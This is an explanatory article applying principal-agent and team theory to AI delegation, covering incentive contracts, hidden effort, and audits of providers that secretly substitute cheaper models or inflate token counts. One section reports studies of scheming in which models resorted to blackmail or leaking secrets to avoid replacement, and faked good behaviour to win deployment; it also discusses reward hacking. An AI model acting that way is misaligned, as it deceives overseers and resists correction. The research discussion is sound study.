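# Principal-agent and team theory as models for delegating tasks to AI systems

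## Who is the principal, who is the agent, and what is hidden?

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that deals with delegation between parties whose interests differ. The principal gives the agent a task and bears the result, but cannot see everything the agent does or knows. In the older theory of teams, everyone wants the same outcome, and the difficulty is that each member knows something different. Economists developed both theories for people and firms. Researchers now apply them to AI systems because whoever gives such a system a task also sees only part of what it does.

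### A repair with only the patch in view

Suppose a firm finds that its billing program sometimes charges customers twice. It assigns the bug to a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. An hour later the agent returns a patch with a note that all tests pass. The firm does not see which files the agent read or how many explanations it tried. It also cannot tell whether the agent found the cause of the bug or only suppressed the second charge in the cases the tests cover.

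The firm is the principal. For now, we treat the coding agent and the company that sells it as a single agent that pays for its own computing. A contract is a rule linking what the principal can observe to what the agent receives, in this case a payment.

In an invented example, a thorough repair is worth 100 to the firm and costs the agent 30 in computing, while a shallow one is worth 40 and costs 10. If the firm could observe everything, it would ask for the thorough repair and pay 30, keeping 70. This is called the first best, meaning the best outcome when everything is observable. The firm cannot pay less than 30 because of the participation constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it.

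If the firm can see only that a patch has arrived, and pays a flat price *p*, the agent nets *p* − 30 from thorough work and *p* − 10 from shallow work, so it does shallow work at any price. The flat price violates the incentive constraint, which requires that the agent gain at least as much from doing what the principal wants as from doing anything else. A firm that understands this offers 10, gets the shallow patch, and nets 30.

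The firm does better with a free review that catches half of all shallow patches and never rejects a thorough one. If the firm pays only for patches that survive review, the incentive constraint becomes *p* − 30 ≥ *p*/2 − 10, so *p* must be at least 40. By paying 40, the firm keeps 60, which is the second best, the most it can get while the agent's work stays hidden. The agent receives 10 more than its costs. This surplus is an agency rent, and it arises because the firm here can withhold payment for a rejected patch but cannot fine the agent.

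### Three kinds of missing information

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), the manuscript of a standard textbook published in 2002, traces such losses to conflicting objectives and decentralized information. Both have to be present. An agent with different aims but no private information poses no problem, since the principal can write the action it wants into the contract and check that the agent took it.

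They then separate three ways in which information can be missing:

- **Hidden action**, or moral hazard: the agent chooses something after taking the task that the principal cannot observe. The depth of the repair is an example.
- **Hidden information**, or adverse selection: the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as its cost, its ability or its aims. Economists call these private characteristics the agent's type. The seller of the coding agent may know that it usually fails on database faults.
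- **Non-verifiability**: both sides know a fact, but no enforcer can confirm it. The firm and the seller may agree in private that the patch works and that nobody will ever be able to maintain it, while no arbitrator could establish as much.

In Laffont and Martimort's treatment, non-verifiability is the mildest of these problems, since it generally causes no loss of efficiency by itself. That result depends on two assumptions they make throughout their book, that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with no bargaining, and that a benevolent court will enforce the contract. They admit in a footnote that the assumption about the court is stronger than it seems, because judges may need incentives too. A firm and its software supplier can go to court, but when one program delegates to another, the operator's own software has to enforce the contract.

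### When everyone wants the same thing

In a different version of the example, two coding agents share the repair. One changes the database, the other changes the code that reads from it, and their only goal is a working billing program. The database agent renames a column, the other agent doesn't know, and the program crashes. Neither agent shirked or lied, and a bonus would not have helped. A message about the change, or an earlier rule against renaming columns, would have prevented the crash.

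This is a team in the sense of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who in 1972 defined a team as an organization whose members "have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Radner's dictionary entry (2018) adds common beliefs and places team theory midway between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. The information structure specifies who observes what before acting. In the general problem, as *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) describes it, the team takes this structure as given and chooses a decision rule for each member in advance. Each rule can use only what that member will know, and the rules together should give the best expected result.

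*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the same distinction as one between coordination and cooperation. Drivers coordinate when they settle on which side of the road to use, and they cooperate when they stay on that side even though crossing over to overtake would get them home sooner. Team theory covers coordination, and principal-agent theory covers cooperation.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that competing incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, because an agent with the same incentives as the principal can still do what the principal does not want if the two know different things. That observation is right. Laffont and Martimort require both conflicting goals and different information, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology, since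 they would call a case where only information differs a team problem. The label matters in practice because the remedies differ. A team needs better messages and rules, while an agent with other aims needs better incentives or tighter control.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) joined the two theories by asking how the head of an organization can get self-interested employees to behave as if they formed a team. The head could pay employees only when they make the right decision. This works only if the head knows what the right decision was, which Groves thought "quite unreasonable" to assume in a complex organization. Profit sharing requires the head to know only the total result, but it cannot single out the employee who decided badly. Groves also noted that the compensation in his model can be read as a "success indicator" instead of money, an interpretation later writers needed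 for agents that have no use for money.

### Where the two theories came from

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, started with teams because they were "a particularly simple form of organization", and he considered studying them a first step in a much larger job. According to Arrow, Marschak's purpose was to bring the cost of information into the theory of how organizations allocate resources, which had treated that cost as negligible. Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated a mathematical treatment, *Team Decision Problems*, which appeared in a statistics journal in 1962, and their book followed in 1972.

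Worries about incentives go back much further. Laffont and Martimort find the participation constraint in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that a man's wages "must at least be sufficient to maintain him". They also find hidden action there, in French landlords' complaints that tenants who owed them half the harvest used the landlords' cattle for carting, which earned profits the tenants kept in full, instead of for ploughing. Formal theory came in the 1970s. George Akerlof, Michael Spence, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed that private information did not fit into the prevailing theory of competitive markets, and many theorists then returned to the simplest case, an exchange between two parties. Laffont and Martimort's textbook collects their results. A parallel school developed in Moscow from 1969 around Vladimir Burkov. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems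 Theory*, reports that in the early years neither tradition cited the other, although both studied a principal who sets the rules for agents with their own goals and information.

### Four relations behind one patch

The coding agent and its seller are separate parties, though the billing example treated them as one. The seller is a company, here called the provider, that runs an AI model and sells its output. The model may have delegated parts of the repair to other copies of itself. A single patch can involve up to four acts of delegation, which differ in nearly every respect relevant to the theory.

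| Relation (principal first) | What each side is after | What the principal cannot see | What serves as the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and provider | The customer wants good work at a low price; the provider wants revenue above its computing costs | Which model ran, and how much work it did | A payment, per task or per token (the small unit of text by which providers bill) |
| Developer and model | The developer wants the behaviour it had in mind; training pushes the model toward whatever scores well | Whether a high score came from that behaviour | A training reward |
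| User and model | The user wants this task done; the model acts on the dispositions that training left in it | What the model read, tried and left out of its report | Instructions and permissions |
| Coordinating model and sub-agent | The coordinating model needs parts that fit together; the sub-agent works to its own instructions | The files, tool results and reasoning behind the sub-agent's answer | An allocation of budget and access, and a rule for accepting the answer |

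Economics applies most directly to the customer and the provider, since the provider is a firm with costs and an interest in profit. But the hidden choice is broader than a textbook worker's choice of effort. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) starts from the point that billing by computation rewards hidden effort too little. It adds that customers who delegate a task increasingly delegate the choice of tool too, so the agent in the paper chooses between models as well as how hard to work.

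Developers don't pay models, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 to treat the reward model, the component that scores a language model's answers during training, as the contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) starts from this reading, in which reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer meant) is the expected result of an incomplete contract. Unlike the textbook agent, an AI model cannot refuse its own training, so the participation constraint does not apply. Each side also lacks information about the other. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Berkeley dissertation, bases its whole approach on a system that is uncertain about the principal's true goal, whereas Laffont and Martimort's principal knows what it wants and can put it in writing.

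The developer trains the model before the user meets it, which makes the developer a second principal, absent from the conversation but still influential. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes a shopping experiment by Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson in which a model that held more firmly to its earlier alignment training could override the user's preferences. LaCroix would also include the people whom a system affects but who never asked it for anything.

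Papers differ on who the agent is. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats the language model as the agent and contrasts this with earlier work by Eden Saig and colleagues, in which the agent is the company selling the service. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes research on pricing, which concerns users and providers, from its own subject, which is designers and the systems they train. A result about one pair may not help with another. If the firm in the example pays only for patches that survive review, the provider has a reason to run its better model. The model itself receives nothing, and it will go about the repair as before unless the provider changes its training or instructions.

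### Are systems of several models a principal-agent problem?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue for treating a coordinating model as the principal and its sub-agents as the agents. The coordinating model splits up a task, assigns the pieces, and sees and combines the results, for instance by a vote. They argue that such a system has both private information and conflicting goals, so it can suffer agency loss, their term for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it gets.

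They give three reasons why information stays hidden. First, each sub-agent works in its own context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once, and the principal doesn't see what the sub-agent reads there unless the sub-agent reports it. Second, the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, are hard to interpret. One can print them out, but in a large model it is very hard to work out from them what computation they carry out. Third, the model reveals only part of its reasoning. The explanation that comes with an answer is typically composed afterwards, and some newer designs reason in internal states that never become text.

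Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. Separate contexts are a design decision, and an operator can log every file and command, so the remaining obstacle is the effort of reviewing the logs. Rauba and colleagues mostly use the word "costly" themselves, and they explain why the difficulty differs between principals. A person runs out of time, and gains nothing by delegating if monitoring takes longer than the task. A supervising model can run for longer, but its context window fills up, and models tend to lose track of material in long inputs. Opaque weights and unfaithful explanations are harder to get around, because even a complete log would not remove them.

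To illustrate conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues cite experiments on scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information to pursue a goal the principal does not share. In one set of simulations, models from every developer tested resorted at least sometimes to blackmail or leaking secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goals. Using economists' categories, Rauba and colleagues classify scheming as moral hazard when a model secretly works against its principal now, and as adverse selection when it behaves well to win trust and wider deployment that it means to use later.

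The sorting depends on when the contract begins. A used-car dealer hides the car's faults before the sale, while an employee slacks off after being hired. The paper concedes that the notion of a contract with a model is "ill-defined", and suggests treating release outside the developer's laboratory as the moment of signing. That is workable for a model and the public, but it is little help when a supervisor starts up a sub-agent halfway through a job, long after both have been released.

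They also answer the objection that language models may not be rational actors. They argue that developers train these systems to optimize an objective, so utility maximization describes them better than it describes people. But optimizing a model during training does not guarantee that the finished model maximizes anything when someone offers it a reward. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more careful, writing that how AI agents respond to incentives is "less clear" and depends on training.

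The argument is weaker on goals than on information. Nearly all the evidence of conflict is about models and humans, and Rauba and colleagues describe the extension to models scheming against other models as forward-looking. For example, a supervisor and its five sub-agents may all be copies of one model working under one operator's instructions. Their contexts differ, so some copies certainly lack information that others have. Whether their aims also differ is an open question for each such system. If their aims are the same, the six copies are a team, and a reward scheme would address a conflict that doesn't exist.

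## How can a principal reward effort it cannot see?

In the billing example, thorough work always passed the review. In most tasks, though, a careful agent sometimes fails and a careless one sometimes gets lucky, so the result is only a noisy sign of effort. Laffont and Martimort treat this noise as central to the hidden-action problem. If effort determined the result exactly, the principal could infer effort from the result, and paying for results would be as good as paying for effort.

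### Two levels of effort, two outcomes

In the basic model, the principal offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses it, and if it accepts, it chooses whether to work. "Effort" can mean any hidden action, such as extra computing, that helps the principal and has a cost to the agent. Working costs the agent *c* and idling costs nothing. The job succeeds with probability *p*₁ if the agent works and with a lower probability *p*₀ if it idles.

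The principal sees only success or failure, so the contract consists of two payments, *s* after a success and *f* after a failure. Assume for now that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payment, and that refusing the job would earn it zero. It will work if

*p*₁*s* + (1 − *p*₁)*f* − *c* ≥ *p*₀*s* + (1 − *p*₀)*f*.

This is the incentive constraint. Collecting terms gives

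*s* − *f* ≥ *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Only the difference between the payment for success and the payment for failure motivates the agent, and that difference has to be large when effort changes the odds of success only slightly.

Now suppose the agent has no money to lose, so *f* cannot be negative, a constraint economists call limited liability. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to work pays nothing for failure and *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) for success. The agent receives *p*₁*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) on average, which leaves it a rent of *p*₀*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) after subtracting the cost of working.

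The agent earns this rent because it could accept the contract, idle, and still collect *s* with probability *p*₀, so working must leave it at least as well off. For a given *p*₁, the principal must therefore pay more to motivate an agent that is more likely to succeed without trying.

Suppose a success is worth 100 to the firm and a failure nothing, and effort costs the agent 6 and raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.9. To induce effort, the firm must pay 6/0.3 = 20 for a success. Expected pay is then 18, of which 12 is rent, and the firm keeps 90 − 18 = 72. This is more than the 60 it would keep by paying nothing and accepting careless work, but less than the 84 it would keep if it could observe effort and pay only 6 for it.

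The rent of 12 is a transfer from the firm to the agent, so it creates waste only when it deters the firm from paying for effort. Suppose a success is worth 50. Effort then adds 0.3 × 50 = 15 in expected value at a cost of 6, a net gain of 9. But the firm keeps 45 − 18 = 27 if it pays for effort and 30 if it accepts careless work, so it accepts careless work and the net gain is lost. With these probabilities, effort is worth its cost whenever a success is worth more than 20, but the firm will pay for it only when a success is worth more than 60.

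If the agent doesn't know how to do the job, effort barely raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the required bonus grows without limit as that gap shrinks. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly objects to performance pay for AI agents because they often lack competence rather than motivation. It adds that such pay would require giving them some notion of self-interest, which could make alignment harder. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, applies the model to learning agents, with a new contract at every step of a longer task and, again, no negative payments.

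### Selling the project to the agent

The rent shrinks as the amount the firm can charge the agent for a failure grows. If the firm can charge up to 5, it pays 15 for a success, which keeps the gap between the two outcomes at 20, and the rent falls from 12 to 7. If it can charge 12, it pays 8 for a success. The agent's expected pay is then 6, its rent is zero, and the firm keeps the full 84.

The firm could also sell the project to the agent, which pays 84 in advance and keeps whatever the project yields. The agent expects 90 − 6 − 84 = 0 if it works and 60 − 84 = −24 if it idles, so it works. It does so because it bears the full consequences of its choice. When a success is worth 50, a price of 39 also induces the agent to make the effort that the firm gave up on above. Laffont and Martimort conclude that hidden action causes no loss when the agent is risk-neutral and can bear the losses.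 However, the agent needs much more money for a sale than for the contract with a penalty of 12, since it could lose everything it paid.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, equate selling a project to the agent with giving a robot the true human utility function. Since nobody can write that function down, they suggest getting closer to it. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad press. This describes the goal well but doesn't make it much easier to reach. A firm can sell a project because money measures most of what the firm wants and the buyer already wants money, whereas a developer who could give an AI system the true objective would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

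The rent has no obvious counterpart in training, because a training reward is a number that the developer can raise at no expense or make as negative as it likes. Limited liability matters more for the company selling an AI service, which may refund its fee but will rarely agree to cover all of a customer's losses from a bad answer.

### When the agent dislikes risk

Most people, and many firms, prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. If the principal could see effort, it would pay such a risk-averse agent a flat amount and bear all the risk. When effort is hidden, a flat payment fails as it did in the billing example, so the agent has to bear some of the risk and wants compensation for doing so.

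Laffont and Martimort measure the agent's satisfaction as the utility of its pay minus the cost of effort. The cheapest contract that induces effort gives the agent pay with a utility of *c* + (1 − *p*₁)*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) after a success and *c* − *p*₁*c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) after a failure. In the example these are 8 and −12, the same numbers as for the agent with 12 to lose, but now in units of utility. Suppose that giving the agent a utility of *u* takes a payment of *u* + 0.025*u*². The firm then pays 9.6 for a success and charges 8.4 for a failure, which costs it 7.8 on average. If effort were visible, a flat payment of 6.9 would be enough.

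The difference of 0.9 is a risk premium. Unlike the rent, it benefits nobody, because the agent is no better off than if it had refused the job.

| Agent | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Expected pay | Principal keeps | Principal wants effort if success is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort visible, risk-neutral | 6 | 6 | 6 | 84 | 20 |
| Effort hidden, risk-neutral, can lose 12 | 8 | −12 | 6 | 84 | 20 |
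| Effort hidden, risk-neutral, can lose nothing | 20 | 0 | 18 | 72 | 60 |
| Effort hidden, risk-averse, can lose 8.4 | 9.6 | −8.4 | 7.8 | 82.2 | 26 |

With only two levels of effort, the principal either pays for the whole gap or gives up. When effort can vary continuously, it compromises. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the agent a fixed sum plus a share α of what it produces, and finds that the best share is

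α = 1/(1 + *r*σ²*k*),

where *r* measures the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *k* is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. If *r* or σ² is zero, the share is 1 and the agent in effect owns the project. If *r*σ²*k* equals 1, the share is a half, and with quadratic effort costs the agent supplies half the first-best effort. Insurance weakens incentives in this sense.

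Holmström defends such proportional contracts as hard to game. A salesperson with a monthly target may push sales into next month once the target is met or out of reach, whereas a constant commission makes every sale worth the same. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* also uses a proportional contract. But when the agent has no wealth, a share can be an expensive way to pay. If a failed job in the example is still worth 40, the agent needs a third of the output to be willing to work. That costs the firm 31.3 on average, compared with 18 for the bonus of 20. The share costs more because it also pays the agent when the job fails, and this payment does nothing to motivate the agent.

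### Why pay follows evidence and not value

In the earlier example of the agent with nothing to lose, suppose the firm can now tell a solid success from a spectacular one. A spectacular success happens one time in ten whether the agent works or not, perhaps because the bug turns out to have caused three other faults. The chance of a solid success is 0.8 with effort and 0.5 without. The firm should now pay 20 for a solid success and nothing for a spectacular one, which lowers its expected payment from 18 to 16. Paying 20 for a spectacular success too would add 2 to the expected payment without giving the agent any more reason to work, since effort doesn't change the chance of a spectacular success.

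A principal who cannot see effort can base pay on each outcome's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome with effort divided by its probability without. The ratio is 1.6 for a solid success, 1 for a spectacular one and 0.25 for a failure. Laffont and Martimort prove that when a risk-neutral agent has no assets to lose, the principal can pay only for the outcome with the highest ratio.

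For a risk-averse agent, concentrating pay in this way would be too risky, so the contract spreads it out. With two levels of effort, Holmström's formula for the payment *s*(*x*) after outcome *x* is

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*_L(*x*)/*f*_H(*x*)].

The left side rises with pay, because *u*′, the value of one more unit of money, falls as the agent gets richer. On the right, λ sets the general level of pay, μ is positive and reflects the incentive constraint, and *f*_H and *f*_L are the probability densities of the outcome with high and low effort. The agent receives a bonus for outcomes that are more likely with high effort and a pay cut for the others. The formula does not include the outcome's value to the principal.

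Holmström calls this "quite surprising", because the principal doesn't need to infer whether the agent worked. It designed the contract to make the agent work, so it already knows that the agent did. But the contract has to discourage idling in advance, and the cheapest way to do that is to attach pay to the outcomes whose probability idling would reduce most.

The resulting contracts can look perverse. In an example from Laffont and Martimort, an agent that works has a one-third chance each of a bad, middling or good outcome, while an agent that idles has a two-thirds chance of the middling outcome and a one-sixth chance of each of the others. They conclude that the principal must pay the agent equally for the best and worst outcomes and nothing for the middling one. This holds only if the agent is at least somewhat risk-averse. If effort costs the agent 6, a risk-neutral agent will work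 for 18 after either the good or the bad outcome, or for 36 after the good outcome alone, and both contracts cost the principal 12 on average.

If a contract sometimes pays less for better results, an agent that can spoil its own results would exploit it, for instance by making a great success look like a moderate one. Economists therefore often require that pay never fall as output rises, or assume that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of effort.

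### Which extra signals are worth using?

The same reasoning shows what else a contract should depend on. The informativeness principle, which Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved for a risk-averse agent, says that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it reveals something about the agent's action that the outcome has not already revealed. Formally, a signal *y* is worthless if the joint density of *x* and *y* under action *a* splits into two factors,

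*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) *h*(*x*, *a*),

so that the action appears only alongside *x*. Statisticians then call *x* a sufficient statistic for *a*.

In car insurance, for example, if careful driving prevents accidents but doesn't affect how bad they are, the insurer can judge a driver's care only by whether an accident happened. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and pay for all the remaining damage. A signal can also help by showing the role of luck. Holmström considers a repairman whose machine may break down because of a part he can't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should be paid more when the part was outside his control.

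Any free, informative signal has some value, even if it is often wrong, because a small enough adjustment to pay improves incentives while adding almost no risk. The gain can also be considerable when the agent has no wealth. Suppose that in the original example a reviewer skims the agent's logs and approves of them with probability 0.6 if the agent worked and 0.5 if it idled, whatever the outcome. The firm can then pay 25 only when the job succeeds and the reviewer approves, which happens with probability 0.54 if the agent worked and 0.30 if it idled. Expected pay falls from 18 to 13.5.

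Under limited liability, however, not every informative signal is valuable. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, show that an informative signal can be worthless when it arrives only where pay is already zero. If the firm pays nothing for failed jobs, reading their logs gives it no further way to punish idling. The logs would matter only if a failure with good logs could be at least as strong evidence of effort as a success. Holmström observed that principals often investigate only after bad results, which is useful in his model because the agent's pay can still fall. When failure already pays nothing, the firm should usually inspect successes instead.

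Agents also have more than two choices. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, find that a signal may be worthless if it separates the desired action only from its nearest alternative. For example, a count of the files a coding agent read may distinguish a careful repair from a hasty one, but it won't help if the agent's real temptation is to read everything and then rewrite the tests. A signal that separates the desired action from every alternative has value, except in rare cases where several temptations balance exactly.

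### Which assumption does the work?

Noise is enough to make pay depend on results, because an agent that dislikes effort must earn more for success than for failure if it is to work. This gap grows as results become weaker evidence of effort. But noise alone costs the principal nothing, as selling the project to the agent shows. The agent's income then rises one for one with the value of the outcome, not with the likelihood ratio. Pay should follow the likelihood ratio only if the principal also has a reason to limit the agent's rent or risk.

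The rent arises when an agent with limited liability can succeed without working. If *p*₀ is zero, there is no rent, even if hard work often fails. The risk premium arises when a risk-averse agent can work and still fail. If *p*₁ is 1, a failure proves that the agent idled, so the principal can threaten a severe penalty that a working agent will never pay. A review that lets bad work through therefore raises the rent for an agent with limited liability, while a review that rejects good work raises the risk premium for a risk-averse one. Either payment can lead a principal to give up on worthwhile effort.

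Even the loss from an agent's risk aversion depends on punishment being limited. James Mirrlees showed that when noise follows a normal distribution, a principal can come as close as it likes to the first best by combining a flat wage with a severe penalty for extremely bad results. Such results are so much more likely when the agent is idle that an agent who works has little to fear. Holmström considers this solution extremely unrealistic, and it works only if the principal can lower the agent's utility without limit.

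## Can a customer stop an AI provider from secretly using a cheaper model?

A company that buys answers from an AI provider sees the text and the bill, but not which model produced the text. Charging for a strong model while running a cheap one is a hidden action, much like idling in the last section. The customer can look for evidence of a switch, or pay in a way that makes switching unprofitable.

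### What payment per token rewards

Providers usually charge a fixed price per token. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that a provider can then raise its margin by answering with a cheaper model. Suppose it charges $10 for a million tokens, which cost it $6 to produce with a strong model and $1 with a weak one. Switching to the weak model raises its margin from $4 to $9. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it came from the weak model or, by chance, from the strong one, because both models' output is partly random.

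The same price gives a provider a reason to add tokens, since each extra token earns more than it costs. The provider can even add tokens to the bill without changing the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four. Competition makes this worse, because a dishonest provider can advertise half the usual price per token and report twice as many tokens.

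One safeguard is to make providers disclose the probability the model gave to each token, so that customers can reject ways of splitting the text into tokens that the model would never have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so a provider cannot expect to do it efficiently. But a provider could still overcharge with a simpler procedure, which splits a few tokens and then checks once whether the result is plausible. This could inflate the bills for a small Llama model by up to 11.2% under very permissive sampling settings, and by up to 0.28% under stricter ones.

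The proposed remedy is to charge per character. To remove any gain from re-splitting a text into different tokens, every split must cost the same, including the split into single characters. When a text's price is the sum of its token prices, each token must therefore cost the sum of its characters' prices. This removes only the gain from re-splitting. The provider still earns more from a longer answer and can charge as much for the weak model's characters as for the strong model's.

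Under a flat subscription, the provider saves money by doing less, which reverses the incentive to pad. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose performance on complex engineering tasks declined in 2026. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort level to medium. These changes were meant to save tokens and reduce waiting times, so they are weak evidence of profit-seeking, but a provider with flat-rate subscribers gains from them.

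### Can the customer check which model answered?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried out the available tests on providers that try to avoid detection. One of the hardest substitutes to spot was a quantized copy, which is the same model with its weights stored at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Classifiers trained to tell four models from their quantized copies were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at most, and a hidden instruction could often change even that answer.

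A statistical comparison of outputs worked somewhat better on larger models, but it failed when the provider mixed answers from the genuine model and a quantized copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Testing with well-known benchmark questions is no more reliable, since a provider can recognize them and send them to the genuine model.

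Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, provide more information. But many providers don't supply them, and the customer needs its own copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust solution. It runs the model in a sealed part of the chip and lets the customer verify which weights are loaded. In their test, using it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But the provider has to agree to use it, and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

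A later audit, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), covers 16 models and also estimates what share of requests a substitute answered. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, check whether a relay, a middleman that forwards requests to a developer's model, delivers the reasoning effort the customer selected. Their method compares the service with itself, so it needs no reference copy.

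The auditor sends each puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort level it is paying for and once at a lower one, and scores both answers. If the relay secretly reduces the paid request to the lower level, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The auditor starts with a total of 1 and bets a fraction *f* of the current total on the paid answer each time. A win multiplies the total by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The auditor certifies the relay if the total reaches 20. A cheating relay has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, so the auditor can stop testing at any time without raising the risk of wrongly certifying a cheat above 5%.

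The method could certify 20 of the 27 models tested, sometimes with as few as 14 requests. Six of seven commercial relays failed at least one audit. Some had lowered the effort, while others had raised it, which profits a relay that resells tokens at a mark-up. A failed audit is weaker evidence than a passed one, since the method could not certify the other seven models. A relay could also pass while using a cheaper model for everything, as long as it increased that model's effort when asked.

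### Why the best payment rule is a statistical test

Payment can deter a switch that the customer could never prove. Suppose the provider saves *b* per task by using the weak model, and the customer scores each answer and pays *w*ⱼ for score *j*. The strong model earns that score with probability *h*ⱼ and the weak one with probability *l*ⱼ. The provider will use the strong model if

Σ *w*ⱼ(*h*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ) ≥ *b*.

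Suppose also that the customer wants to keep its largest possible payment, *B*, as low as it can. Paying for a score helps only if the strong model is more likely to earn it, so the customer should pay the full *B* for every such score and nothing for the others. The left side is then *B* times the sum of the positive differences *h*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ. This sum is the total variation distance between the two models' score distributions, and *B* must equal *b* divided by it. The customer therefore pays *B* whenever a statistician would guess from the score that the strong model wrote the answer.

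For example, suppose the strong model gives poor, good or excellent answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the weak model does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If *b* is 6, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the customer pays 20 for a good or excellent answer and 18 on average. These payments are the same as in the last section, where effort raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9.

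A customer who instead wants the lowest average payment should pay only for excellent answers, which the strong model is three times as likely to produce. The payment for each excellent answer is then 6/0.2 = 30, but the average over all answers falls to 9. However, an honest provider earns nothing on 70% of its answers.

Saig and colleagues prove the general result for any number of models and for a customer who knows only an upper limit *b* on what the provider could save. The lowest possible maximum payment is *b*/(1 − *R*), where *R* is the sum of the test's two error rates. The lowest possible average payment is *b*/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the test's false positive rate divided by its true positive rate. If there are several cheaper models, the test has to work against the one, or the mixture of them, that most resembles the strong model.

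They calculated such contracts for three sizes of Code Llama, an open model for programming, on two sets of coding problems. The easier set required higher payments because the largest model outperformed the smaller ones by less. Allowing for uncertainty about the provider's costs added about 15%.

Payment by results has the same limit as the audits. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 78.17% of the questions in a general knowledge benchmark, and its quantized copy 77.84%. To deter a provider from switching to the quantized copy, the bonus for each correct answer would have to be about 300 times what the provider saves per question. But the customer loses little from this switch, at least on questions like these.

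The payment rule discourages a provider from sending only some requests to the weak model, a tactic that defeats many audits. On average over the customer's requests, sending one to the weak model reduces the expected payment by more than the provider saves. A provider that can recognize easy requests may still profit from sending those to the weak model, because the difference in quality is smallest on them.

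### Choosing both the model and the number of tokens

So far the provider has chosen only the model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson also let it choose how many tokens to spend. A model that spends *x* tokens produces output of quality

*q* = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)),

where *M* is the most it can achieve and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. Each token costs the provider *c*, in the same units as quality, and the customer pays a share α of the output's value. The provider adds tokens until the last one only just pays for itself, which happens when α*Mk e*^(−*kx*) = *c*. Solving for *x* gives

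*x* = (1/*k*) ln(α/*t*), with *t* = *c*/(*Mk*).

The number *t* is the activation threshold. At any share below it, even the first token costs more than it earns, so the provider does nothing. Above it, quality is *M*(1 − *t*/α), and the customer keeps

(1 − α)*M*(1 − *t*/α) = *M*(1 + *t* − α − *t*/α).

This is greatest when *t*/α² = 1. With a single model, the best share is therefore α = √*t*, and the customer keeps *M*(1 − √*t*)². The provider then spends half as many tokens as in the first best, which corresponds to a share of 1.

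If the provider has only a strong model, with *M* = 90 and *t* = 0.09, the customer does best by offering it a share of 0.30. This yields quality of 63, and the customer keeps 44.1. Suppose the provider also has a weak model, with *M* = 60 and *t* = 0.01. Its profit from either model is *M*[α − *t* − *t* ln(α/*t*)]. At a share of 0.30, the provider earns 9.1 from the strong model and 15.4 from the weak one, so it switches to the weak one. The strong model is more profitable only above a share of about 0.73.

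| Share offered | Model the provider uses | Quality | Customer keeps | Provider's profit |
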